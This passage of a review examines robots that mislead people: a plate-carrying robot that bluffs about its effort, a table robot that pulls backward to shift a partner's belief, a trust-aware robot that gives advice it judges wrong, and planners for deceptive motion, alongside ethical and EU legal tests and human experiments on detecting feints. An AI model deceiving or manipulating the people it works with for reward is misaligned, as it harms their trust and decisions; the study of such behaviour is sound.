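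Losey and Sadigh report that pulling produced the highest estimate, and they describe the person as misled into thinking that the robot had no interest in the goal. But they don't say whether that estimate ended above or below 5. If it ended below, the person's belief became more accurate, and "misled" is the wrong word for the change in their estimate. If it ended above, the robot replaced an underestimate with an overestimate. The fall in the person's costs doesn't settle this, since an overestimate could also have got them pushing in time.

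Their measure of communication doesn't distinguish informing from misleading either. It is the share of the robot's total force that pushes the table away from the goal. A conservative robot scores zero, even though people learn from its gentle pushes, while a robot with a faulty motor could score highly. The one-plate bluff would also score zero by any similar standard, since bringing a plate is progress. The measure identifies actions that look counterproductive, which helps show that the planner does something unusual. Telling whether an action informs or misleads would require comparing the person's error about the robot's weight before and after it.

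Pulling does the robot little good if the person doesn't learn from it. Losey and Sadigh paired the robot with simulated people who never changed their estimate, and with others who expected it to repeat its latest action. With these people, the robot that assumed trust could do worse than the conservative and optimistic ones, because it had put effort into moving the table the wrong way. It lost less if it assumed the person learned quickly, because it then expected a short pull to be enough. Losey and Sadigh recommend this assumption when designers are unsure how much people trust the robot. It limits the pulling, but the belief the person forms can still be false.

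A real person might also find the backward pull suspicious. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies simulated players who cannot reason as deeply about their opponents as their opponents can about them. These players can't work out how someone is deceiving them, but they can notice behaviour that doesn't fit any opponent they know of. They then stop relying on their usual inferences and act defensively, for example by rejecting offers of money at a cost to both sides. In the two games tested, this reduced how much the deeper reasoners exploited them.

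The same alarm ought to go off when a robot drags a table backward, because no conservative robot would do that. It would not go off when the robot brings a single plate, because a robot with a high effort weight would do the same. Such an alarm therefore catches strange behaviour more readily than ordinary behaviour chosen to mislead. Alon and colleagues also warn that an oversensitive alarm can lead people to see deception where there is none.

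### Misleading acts that nobody programmed

The formula that Dragan and colleagues use for deceptive motion explicitly rewards a low belief in the true goal. Nothing like it appears in the plate or table examples. The robot's reward counts plates, distance and effort, and the misleading action comes out of an ordinary search for the highest score. Someone inspecting the reward function for an instruction to deceive would find none. (In the pendulum experiment in the same paper, by contrast, the designers scripted the robot's unhelpful pushes in advance.)

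The designers still had to choose a model of a person whose beliefs the robot could change. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) show how much that choice matters. They simulated a robot and a person searching 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear, and its reward depends on the person's injuries and the time lost. In one version, people who distrust the robot ignore its advice and use their own judgement. In another, they do the opposite of what it recommends.

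The robot manipulated trust only with contrary people, who tended to defy its advice when they distrusted it. When trust was low, it gave advice that it estimated to be wrong, so that the person would do the opposite. When trust was near the midpoint, it could also give wrong advice to lower trust further, because a person who reliably does the opposite is as useful to it as one who reliably complies. A failure lowered trust more than a success raised it, so distrust developed faster than trust.

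The robot here shared the team's goals, so misleading behaviour doesn't require a conflict of interest. Guo and colleagues largely corrected the behaviour by giving the robot extra points for advice that turned out to be right, with more points early in the mission. When an accurate robot faced contrary people who distrusted it from the start, the extra points raised average final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 but lowered the mission score from −768 to −833. So the manipulation helped with the task, provided the robot was right about how people would respond to its advice. When people simply ignored the advice, a robot that expected contrariness scored −809 without the extra points, against −711 for one with the correct model.

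A robot and a person with the same reward can also do best if the robot reveals nothing about what it can do. Sagheb and colleagues simulated a five-step task in which the two earned one point for reaching a nearby block together or two points for a distant one. Some robots could help with either block and others only with the near one, and the person thought there was a 20 per cent chance that their robot was the more capable kind. From some starting positions, the best plan was for both kinds of robot to head for the near block, which left the person unable to tell them apart. Demonstrating an ability takes time, and in a short task the pair may not be able to make up that time. As tasks grew longer, or people learned faster, the best plan was more often for the robot to reveal what it could do.

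In other tasks the best plan is to reveal a limitation by failing on purpose. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a table-clearing robot that can't lift a full bottle at the far end of its reach. Its partner can discover this only if the robot tries and fails. The partner may then learn to empty the bottle first, which improves every later round. In the paper's model, the partner learns from an attempt with a fixed probability, and the robot weighs the immediate loss against the possible gains in the remaining rounds.

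The robot that fails with the bottle and the robot that returns with one plate look much the same to a person watching, because both do less than the person had hoped. But the bottle robot's failure shows a real limit, while the plate robot is faking one.

### What the robot has to know

The plate robot's bluff depends on knowing the person's effort weight precisely. At a weight of 0.25, the person earns 2 − 1 = 1 point by fetching two plates on the second trip and would also earn 1 point if the robot fetched a single plate, so they are indifferent between the two. At a weight of 0.3, fetching two plates would earn them only 0.8 points, and they would do better to wait. A robot that misjudged the weight and had to make the second trip itself would end up with 2 points, less than it would have got by acting honestly.

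Both sides must also expect the same division of labour. Even when the person knows everything, the plate game has two stable outcomes, because each side is willing to fetch two plates if the other fetches none. Losey and Sadigh assume the robot does the carrying. If the person did it instead, the robot would score 4 points by standing still and would gain nothing by bluffing. They acknowledge that real people and robots won't always settle on the same equilibrium. Two people setting a table can usually sort this out by talking, which the model doesn't allow.

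Some newer planners do not require the robot to know beforehand what the person wants. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that steer people into situations where their actions reveal their goals. This removes one obstacle to misleading people in practice, since a robot could first learn what someone wants and then use that knowledge in its planning.

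People also change how they react to a robot. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, object that game-based planners, including the Stackelberg planners common in work on self-driving cars, assume people will always react to a given action in the same way. The trusting person revises their belief about the robot but never questions the assumption that it isn't trying to influence them. Two trips to the kitchen give them little chance to question it, but after a month of dinners they would probably have seen the robot carry two plates when nobody else was around.

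Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, address this for cars that meet the same drivers repeatedly. Their planner also treats the driver's belief about whether the robot car is assertive or defensive as part of the state, but it estimates that belief from how the person drives and models it as drifting over many encounters. The planner loses points when a driver sees the car as defensive, because such drivers tend not to let it in, and for erratic behaviour, which Mun and colleagues expect to erode trust. A single setting determines how much each penalty counts. Unlike the plate robot, which gets points only for plates, this planner has a preferred belief written into its objective, and the penalty for looking defensive applies even if the car is about to give way.

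## Criteria in ethics and law for separating communication from manipulation

A planner that is rewarded for what a driver believes is built to influence that driver. The planning models contain no definition of manipulation, so they can't be used to determine whether the planner also manipulates the driver. Philosophers, computer scientists and legislators have proposed several definitions. Applying them may require inspecting the robot's software, or finding out what the affected person knew and how they fared.

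### Influence, helpful or harmful

In their work on long-term interaction, Sagheb and colleagues define influence by comparing policies. A policy is a rule that turns everything an agent has observed so far into its next action. The robot starts with a baseline policy π⁰_R and the person with a baseline policy π⁰_H. A new robot policy π′_R is influential if

1. the robot's expected total reward is higher under π′_R than under π⁰_R, and
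2. the person follows a policy other than π⁰_H when interacting with π′_R.

In Sagheb and colleagues' running example, someone is speeding in the left lane, and an autonomous car whose objective rewards safe speeds plans to stay in the right lane. If the car instead merges in front of the driver, and the driver slows down, both conditions hold. In one of their experiments, the car was rewarded for slowing people down, while the people earned points for getting ahead. A car that succeeds in slowing them down meets the same two conditions. The definition doesn't include the person's reward, so it covers both a car that prevents a crash and one that just gets in the way.

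Applying this criterion requires knowing the robot's reward and what both sides would otherwise have done. The second condition also has to be read loosely. A policy already includes a person's reactions to the robot, so someone whose rule is "fetch two plates if the robot brings only one" has the same policy whether or not the robot is bluffing. The driving example suggests that Sagheb and colleagues mean a change in what the person does.

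### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews existing definitions of manipulation and identifies four recurring elements: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It does not combine them into a new definition, because including or excluding any of them raises problems.

A system has an *incentive* to change something about a person if the change would raise its reward. Engineers can check for such an incentive by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows link the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward. If a path from decision to reward runs through the person's belief, the system has an incentive to control that belief. For the arm at the table, the path runs from its movement to the person's belief, then to the cup the person takes and the effort left for the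 arm, whether the movement is an honest swing or a feint.

A system may have an incentive to manipulate people without acting on it, since a weak planner may never find a movement that would work. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless expect incentives to explain a large share of the manipulation that systems learn, so removing them is a way to prevent it. A designer could penalise influence or have the software plan as if its actions had no effect on people's beliefs. For a robot arm, the second remedy would eliminate legible motion as well as feints.

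A system has *intent* if one can understand it as planning for how its behaviour will affect some objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that this definition implies nothing about a machine's mind and doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility. They discuss a version that Ashton, a co-author, adapted from criminal law. Under that version, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

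This is difficult to establish for a chatbot, whose model of the world is hard to isolate within its neural network. The motion planners are easier to examine because their observer model is a separate piece of software. If an engineer switches it off and the arm stops swinging wide, the swing was there for its effect on the observer. Engineers can use this test to distinguish a deliberate swing from one that only avoids a vase, but not to distinguish informing from misleading, because legible and deceptive planners both depend on the observer model.

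*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. People who know about the influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't.

Covertness works poorly as a criterion for legible motion. Hardly anyone who sees an arm swing wide realises that software bent its path to change their mind, so by this criterion a helpful signal looks more like manipulation than persuasion. One could reply that people would agree to the signal if asked, but that defence relies on hypothetical consent rather than awareness. It is also unclear whether people would have to know that the software exists, how engineers trained it, or how it chose this particular path. Asking people whether they noticed a robot's influence may itself prompt them to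 say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

For *harm*, Carroll and colleagues cite a counterfactual definition, under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. The difficulty is deciding which alternative to compare the action with. They raise this problem about recommender systems, where the alternative could be a random feed, a competitor's feed or no platform. The plate example has the same problem, because a person who falls for the one-plate bluff gets half the reward they would have got with an honest robot, but the same reward as if they had fetched all four plates without a robot.

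Some researchers avoid the question of harm by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that software that picks the order of maths exercises would then count as manipulative, although its whole purpose is to change what students know. A robot that makes its goal clear would also be manipulative by this definition.

### Grounds for objection and kinds of deception

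In *SHAPE*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023) presume that influence is acceptable unless some property makes it wrong. They sort the properties that might do so into five groups, for which the title is an acronym.

| Group | Influence may be wrong if |
|---|---|
| Secrecy | the person is not fully aware of the intent to influence them, or of the means |
| Harm | it causes harm |
| Agency | it removes options, attaches costs or offers to them, lacks consent, bypasses reason or is hard to resist |
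| Privacy | it breaks an understanding about the use of personal information, or involves mass surveillance |
| Exogeneity | it puts someone else's interests ahead of the person's own, or gives one group power over another |

Separating intent from means is useful when assessing robots. A patient may know that a therapy robot is there to make them exercise, but not that it does so by faking a weak motor.

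Exogeneity applies most directly to a robot that benefits from a person's belief. It doesn't require that the person end up worse off, only that someone else's interests take precedence over theirs. The one-plate bluff is therefore open to this objection even if the person's outcome is compared with having no robot. Applying the test, however, requires knowing whose interests the robot's effort penalty serves. The bluff may also raise a privacy concern, because it works only if the robot has information about how much the person minds carrying, which it might have gathered by watching them at home for months.

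Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues offer designers a checklist but don't weight its items. They acknowledge that a single surgical cut is enough to count as harm under the checklist, yet people don't generally think surgery is wrong for that reason. Without weights, two designers could agree on every item and still disagree about whether to build the robot.

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, deals with deception alone. A robot deceives if it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to it, and if this serves some ulterior end of the robot or a third party. Danaher distinguishes three kinds by what the signal is about:

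- *External state deception* concerns the world outside the robot, as when a diagnostic robot gives patients a misleading impression of their health to sell them treatment.
- *Superficial state deception* suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks, such as affection.
- *Hidden state deception* conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot has. For example, a robot may turn its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on recording.

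Danaher argues that superficial signals are usually not deceptive. People can judge one another's feelings only by behaviour, so a robot that behaves affectionately, consistently and in every respect, provides the same kind of evidence as a person would. Painted-on eyes fail this standard because nothing else the robot does suggests that it can see.

Concealment troubles Danaher more, and in some relationships it amounts to betrayal. "Thick" relations with family and friends are based on shared history and a sense of belonging, and they bring duties of loyalty. Companies market companion and care robots for such roles, so Danaher would hold those robots to the same duties. A robot barista or a self-driving car may only ever have a "thin" relation with people, like the one between a buyer and a seller.

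Movement doesn't fit neatly into these kinds. An arm that heads for the left cup before taking the right one signals a goal it lacks and conceals the goal it has, so its deception is both superficial and hidden. Danaher's tolerance of superficial signals also assumes that people can check them against the rest of the robot's behaviour. But a person can't check a feint this way until the arm turns, and by then they may have reached for the wrong cup.

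### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act prohibits certain manipulative and deceptive systems. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
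3. These have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Manipulation can count as "purposeful" even if nobody intended it. The European Commission includes systems that learn deceptive techniques simply because these improve their performance. The ban could therefore apply to a robot like the plate carrier, whose bluff results from an ordinary search for a high score. Incidental manipulation does not count if the supplier has taken suitable precautions.

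The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, but it must be serious. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally fall below the threshold, while injuries and lasting damage exceed it. Whether harm is serious also depends on its cumulative effects and on how vulnerable the affected people are.

The EU AI Act's ban could cover a robot's movement, since its wording isn't limited to speech, text or images. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, which would have left out an arm swinging in plain view. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques. The guidelines describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do, which arguably includes a robot's feint.

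The guidelines also include physical machines among their examples for the neighbouring Article 5(1)(b), which protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. One is a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects, and another is an assistive robot that forces older people to take part in activities.

The harm condition would still exclude most of the behaviour that roboticists have modelled, because an extra trip to the kitchen isn't significant harm. A warehouse robot could meet the condition if it feigned weakness every day until a deceived worker injured their back from lifting. Even then, the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

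Consumer law may reach further in practice because it also prohibits misleading commercial practices, but without requiring significant harm. The guidelines cite an EU Court of Justice judgment that even accurate information can mislead if the way a trader presents it distorts a consumer's decision. This could apply to a company that advertised an aggressive self-driving car with genuine but carefully chosen clips.

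The AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. The 2025 guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since extended Article 5 of the Act to AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. The recitals explaining this extension mention no change to the ban on manipulation. The new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, and the 2025 guidelines don't cover them, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

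According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the same amendment moved the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery into the EU's Machinery Regulation. Those requirements are separate from the bans in Article 5. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act still excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A laboratory can therefore build a deceptive robot to study how people respond.

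### Three robots, judged by each test

A robot arm might exaggerate its reach toward its target cup so that the person takes the other one. A rehabilitation robot that could fully support a patient's arm might act as if its motor were weak, making the patient work harder and recover faster. A third robot might bring one plate when it could bring two.

| Test | Exaggerated reach | Feigned weakness in rehabilitation | One plate |
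|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Yes, if the person acts differently and the score rises | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covertness | Usually | Yes, unless the patient knows | Yes |
| Counterfactual harm | Unlikely | Probably not | Yes, compared with an honest robot; no, compared with none |
| Danaher's deception | No | Hidden state | Hidden state |
| Exogeneity | Depends on who set the effort penalty, and why | No, if the objective matches the patient's own aims | Yes, if saving the robot effort serves someone else |
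| Article 5(1)(a) | Not prohibited | Not prohibited without significant harm | Not prohibited |

Intent seems central to manipulation between people, but it doesn't distinguish these robots from one another. Only the reach involves no falsehood, so someone who thinks manipulation requires falsehood can approve of it without asking who benefits. But Carroll and colleagues point out that people can manipulate with the truth, for instance by telling a nervous traveller about real plane crashes to keep them off a flight. An arm that openly reaches for the lighter cup, leaving the heavy one for somebody else, may also be manipulating with the truth.

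The rehabilitation robot and the plate robot both hide their strength, but they differ in whose interests the concealment serves. The rehabilitation robot passes a test based on harm or interests. Both robots are deceptive under Danaher's definition, which leaves open whether the ulterior end can justify the deception.

Similar deceptions can fall into different categories. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues mention a therapy robot that obscures patients' true progress because this may help them recover from strokes or other brain injuries. This is external state deception, because the robot misleads patients about their own performance rather than about itself. Danaher would judge it much as if a human therapist had done it, but would more readily call it betrayal if the robot concealed its own strength. Patients would find the difference hard to see, since in both cases a machine they rely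 on has tricked them into trying harder.

The objections to the one-plate bluff depend mainly on what it is compared with. Losey and Sadigh's own standard adds a comparison with a more suspicious person, and its result depends on what the person believed beforehand. A bystander who sees a robot return with one plate can't observe any of this.

### Deceiving people for their own good

Danaher lists the roboticists Arkin, Wagner and Shim among those who consider some robot deception tolerable or even necessary. They argue that most people admire someone who lied to the Nazi authorities to protect Jews hiding in the basement, and that a robot that could never deceive would have to give them away. They also argue that people flatter one another and keep opinions to themselves to get along, so a robot may need some of the same ability to fit into human company. Isaac and Bridewell, whose account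 Danaher builds on, accept deception whenever it serves a greater good, which for them includes smooth social relations.

Care provides harder examples. Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* considers whether a robot should be given the capacity to deceive patients with dementia to improve their chances of survival, an intention that is good even from the standpoint of patients' rights. This question is separate from whether a particular lie is justified, because a manufacturer that builds in the capacity makes it available in every home where the robot works, including to a later owner with different aims.

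A nudge changes how a choice appears without removing options or altering what people stand to gain. Carroll and colleagues give the example of organ donation, where registrations rise sharply if people are donors unless they opt out. A kitchen robot could similarly nudge people by leaving fruit on the counter and putting the biscuits in a high cupboard. The robot sends no false signal, so Danaher's definition of deception doesn't apply, and the nudge may seem less objectionable for that reason. But it works through inertia rather than argument, and one could object that even a beneficial nudge overrides a person's own deliberation.

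This objection from autonomy applies even without a bad outcome. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues report one view that steering competent adults around their own judgement is disrespectful even when it makes them healthier. They report another view that agency matters mostly because it helps people get what they want, and that people often give some of it up willingly, as when they follow a recipe. The second view seems to fit a patient who has signed up for therapy and would rather not decide how hard to push each time, though it fits less well if nobody asked them.

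Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, reject the focus on the deceiver's motives, arguing that a robot can create false beliefs without anyone intending it and that deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society. Their argument weakens the defence that a deception was well meant, though it doesn't rule out deception that is in fact harmless. The results would have to justify the rehabilitation robot's deception, and a robot that measures only effort could record a patient forcing a damaged shoulder as making progress. A patient who knew that the robot was holding back could tell it to stop.

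Consent is the obvious remedy, and the law already relies on it. The European Commission's guidelines allow subliminal techniques in physical rehabilitation if the treatment meets legal and medical standards, including explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative. A patient who knows exactly when the robot will feign weakness won't be fooled, so the consent would have to be general and given beforehand. For example, the patient could agree that the robot will sometimes give less help than it could without announcing it.

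That protects the patient's autonomy better than it protects their trust. Danaher's concept of betrayal applies to concealment that undermines a relationship, and a patient who agreed to occasional tricks may not feel betrayed by one. But they will have learned that a sagging robot arm may be a trick, so they may keep leaning on it when the motor really is failing.

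## Experiments on reading legible motion and noticing deceptive motion

Whether a feint deceives people depends on what they believe when they see it. The planners estimate that belief with a formula, which roboticists check by showing people a moving robot and asking where they think it is going.

### Stopping the video

In the standard test, a person watches a video of a robot setting off toward one of two objects. They stop the video as soon as they feel sure which object the robot is heading for, and name that object. Dragan and Srinivasa give a wrong answer zero points and a right answer more points the earlier it comes. They slow the videos down, to 28 seconds in one experiment, so that differences in reaction time hardly matter.

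In an early experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to judge two reaches toward the same object, an efficient one and an exaggerated one that their formula rated as more legible. The videos showed a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person whose head the researchers had cropped out so that the eyes wouldn't give away the goal. Some participants took the stop-the-video test, and others rated how well each reach matched what they had expected.

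People scored 6.75 on average when they watched the legible reaches and 5.73 when they watched the efficient ones. Guessing at random moments would have scored 2.5. The difference between the two types of reach was statistically significant but small, and accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

One likely reason is that people disagreed about what an efficient reach looks like. They found the dot's straight path closer to their expectations than its curved one, but this did not hold for HERB's reach. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how they thought HERB would reach for the object and got five different answers. One person thought its big hand would knock over the other object unless it came in from the side. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above.

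Exaggeration helped least when the arm was human. People who watched it guessed accurately but waited longer before answering. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people have such firm expectations about human movement that any oddity makes them less sure. The score doesn't distinguish this caution from a movement that is harder to read, because both delay the answer.

Another weakness of the scoring rule is that someone who guesses wrong after two seconds gets zero, as if they would have kept believing that guess until the gripper closed on the other object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore also estimated the probability of a correct guess at each moment, assuming that everyone starts at even odds and knows the answer by the end. This probability was still higher for the legible reaches throughout.

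### How much exaggeration helps

The same test shows how far a robot should bend its path. Dragan and Srinivasa made seven videos of a dot heading for one of two goals, each with a different value of β, the limit on wasted effort that defines their trust region. The path in the first video was straight, and β doubled from 10 to 320 across the other six. They showed one video to each of 320 people and got 297 usable responses.

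Scores rose with exaggeration up to the middle of the seven levels, where the limit β was 40, and then levelled off. Every path with a β of 20 or more scored significantly higher than the straight one. The choice of path accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in scores, ten times as much as in the earlier experiment.

Dragan and Srinivasa had expected scores to fall for the most exaggerated path. The scores didn't fall significantly, partly because of how the test worked. People watching that path tended to stop the video near the beginning or wait until the end, so the scores contained almost no information about what they thought in between.

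So they ran a follow-up with 90 people, who watched the first half of a path and then had to answer. Confidence was highest at the middle level and lower both for the straight path and at the extreme. People who saw the extreme path were also much more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal, an option that the formula leaves out. (The paper gives the p-value for the drop in confidence between the middle level and the extreme as 0.45, which would mean no real evidence of a drop. But the test statistic printed beside it implies about 0.02, so this is probably a misprint.)

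The best value of β comes from a single scene containing a dot. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) object that researchers usually judge a whole planning method by one such movement between two fixed points. A method that does best on that movement may do badly elsewhere on the table. Comparing ten methods in pairs would also take 45 experiments.

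Wallkotter and colleagues designed eight reaches by hand for a real robot arm, without using any of the formulas, and showed each one to about 80 people, 640 in all. Each viewer saw the first quarter of a reach, then the first half, then three-quarters, then all of it, and guessed each time which of three objects was the target. The researchers could then check any formula against the same guesses.

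Researchers checked ten formulas from six papers, and most had a correlation with people's accuracy of about 0.5 in magnitude. One method had a clearly stronger correlation, as expected, because it uses people's guesses in its calculation. A few formulas ranked the movements backwards because they penalise long paths, whereas people guess better the more of a path they have seen.

In a second experiment, 102 people watched two simulated reaches from one of three angles. The angle changed how well people read the same movement, and the formula of Dragan and Srinivasa wrongly rated the straight reach as more legible. Wallkotter and colleagues did not tune the formulas to their scenes, which may have made some of them less accurate. Even so, a robot that chooses its movements with one of these formulas can predict only roughly what people will think, whether it is meant to inform or mislead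 them.

### Filling tea orders with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the person collected ingredients from bins of the same colour. Unlike people watching a video, the participants could use their guess about the robot's goal, because the sooner they knew which cup it was fetching, the sooner they could start.

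Everyone did the task three times, each with a different kind of motion. Besides predictable and legible motion, the robot used purely functional motion from a standard planner, which tries random positions until it finds a path that hits nothing. The planner produces a different path on each run, and the researchers picked the least legible from a small set. Functional motion therefore probably looked worse here than it usually would.

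The main test was the third order, when the two remaining cups stood close together. People needed 33 per cent less time to work out which cup the robot was reaching for when its motion was legible than when it was predictable, and 17 of the 18 were faster. Fifteen also finished the order sooner, but the average saving in total time was not statistically significant. Some people who had guessed early kept looking back at the robot to check. Twelve of the 18 liked the legible version best.

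People tended to rate the legible reach as more predictable than the straight one, even though it was designed to be less predictable. Some called the straight reach inefficient or mistakenly thought it had started toward the wrong cup. The researchers then showed both reaches to 16 people online who had no tea to make and asked which they would have expected. About 70 per cent of the choices favoured the straight one. People seem to see a movement as natural when they find it helpful. That makes it risky to ask them afterwards whether a robot behaved normally, since their answer may depend on how well things went for them.

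The functional motion provoked suspicion. One participant said that the robot "tricked me", another that it seemed to be playing on purpose, and a couple of people rated this version as the most intelligent of the three. The planner had no observer model and was designed only to avoid collisions, so people can see a trick in a movement that was not planned to deceive them.

Legible motion can also save people work when they are steering the robot. In a physical experiment in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, legible motion cut users' control effort by 27 per cent, because they could see that the robot had picked the right target and handed over control sooner. The task took 12 per cent longer, about 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9, because the robot sometimes started by moving away from the direct path.

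### Passing a robot in a hallway

Two people approaching each other in a corridor need to know on which side they will pass, more than where the other is going. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* studied such encounters between people and a robot in a mock hallway two metres wide. Forty-five people walked back and forth, putting stickers on a board at each end, while a slow wheeled robot repeatedly came the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot.

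| What the robot signalled | How long before the closest point the paths were clear | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence rating (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Its destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |
| A passing side chosen at random | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| The side that both were already drifting toward | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |

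The first column of numbers shows how early the person and the robot settled on courses that would take them past each other at least 0.8 metres apart. Signalling the destination did not help, because everyone could see that the robot was going to the other end. People also changed speed less abruptly when the robot signalled which side it would pass on.

The researchers take early agreement on a passing side as a sign that people had worked out which side the robot would take. But they calculate it from both parties' movements, so a robot that moves aside early will produce the same figure even if the person hasn't noticed anything. The versions that led to earlier agreement also did more of the avoiding. People gave similar answers for all five versions when asked whether they could tell quickly and accurately where the robot wanted to go. The measurements show that the encounters went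 more smoothly, but they are weaker evidence about what people believed.

Committing early to a side was apparently better than not committing, even when that side went against local custom. People and the robot passed on the same customary side in 69 per cent of encounters, so custom might also explain the results. But the robot that chose a side at random broke with custom about half the time and still did better than the one that signalled nothing.

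In a second experiment, another 45 people listened to a spoken passage and answered questions about it on a phone while they walked. They met the two adaptive versions of the robot and the one that signalled nothing. Passing was again settled earlier with the adaptive versions, at 1.78 and 2.35 seconds before the closest point compared with 0.81, but this time people rated all three versions about the same. A robot can evidently make someone's walk easier without the person rating it more highly, although part of the benefit may come from the robot getting out of the way. Researchers who rely on questionnaires could therefore miss a robot's influence when people are busy.

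### When the body and the words disagree

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared body movement with lights, speech and written text on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. In the study, 210 people each watched ten short clips and chose from six answers what they thought the robot would do next.

Without any signal, people answered correctly about 14 per cent of the time, roughly the rate expected from random guessing. Movements such as leaning and crouching raised this to 44 per cent, lights to 58 per cent, speech to 82 per cent and text to 88 per cent. Movement is a fairly poor way to announce a turn if the robot can say "turning left", though it works without a screen and in any language.

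Confidence did not rise with accuracy. People who saw no signal were nearly always wrong, yet they rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7. Body movement tripled accuracy, but confidence was slightly lower, at about 4.2. A researcher who measured only confidence would have wrongly concluded that body movement made the robot harder to read.

Some clips contained contradictory signals, such as text indicating a right turn while the body leaned left. Confidence was no lower than with no signal at all, and trust fell only slightly, although Cohen and colleagues had expected the contradictions to damage both. People lost more confidence when the body contradicted an explicit signal than when two explicit signals conflicted.

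People seem to tolerate a mismatch between what a robot announces and how it moves, which is mildly worrying for anyone who hopes that its movements will expose a false announcement. But the participants were watching online clips and didn't have to step in front of the robot. The researchers also caution that video may make text and speech look more effective than they would be in person.

### How people deceive with movement

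Dragan and colleagues' paper on deceptive motion reports seven studies, including two in which people did the deceiving. In the first, six novices and an animator drew paths for a simple robot character in 11 different layouts. In 67 per cent of the novices' main drawings, the robot exaggerated its movement toward the decoy goal. It switched between the goals in 14 per cent, took an ordinary path to the decoy before turning in 7 per cent, and stayed ambiguous in about 5 per cent.

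These figures count drawings, so they don't mean that two-thirds of people prefer decoys. The same person often changed strategy between layouts to try something new. Many of the exaggerated paths circled the decoy before leaving it, which some participants called hovering. Some participants wanted the robot to dart to its real goal at the end, before anyone could react, while others wanted it to move slowly so that it would look undecided.

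For the fifth study, six other people deceived an observer with their own arms while a motion-capture system recorded them. Three exaggerated their reach toward the wrong object and turned just before reaching it, much as the planner's robot arm does. One lined up their hand with the wrong object first, and another relied more on their torso. The last reached normally for the wrong object, explaining that in a game an exaggerated reach would make an opponent suspicious. The planner can't account for this because its formula doesn't include the possibility that the observer becomes suspicious.

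### Whether observers are fooled

For the second study, Dragan and colleagues recruited 240 people and kept the 234 who passed an attention check. Each person watched a dot follow one path until the clip stopped at an early, middle or late point, then guessed the dot's goal and rated their confidence. The planner's decoy path, the animator's path and a hovering path drawn by one of the novices all fooled people far more than a straight path did.

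The planner did nearly as well as the animator at deceiving viewers. Its smooth curve revealed the true goal sooner, and at the late point 65 per cent of viewers named the right goal. The animator's path was less convincing at the start, when some viewers thought the robot was veering back toward its true goal. The hovering path, which an amateur had drawn, deceived viewers the longest.

A third study, with 313 usable responses from 360 recruits, compared the planner's decoy, ambiguous and switching paths. The decoy path was the most deceptive and the switching path the least. According to the formula, people who see a robot go up the middle should think both goals equally likely and know that they are unsure. Many viewers were unsure, but a surprising number were very confident that the robot was "clearly" heading for one of the goals.

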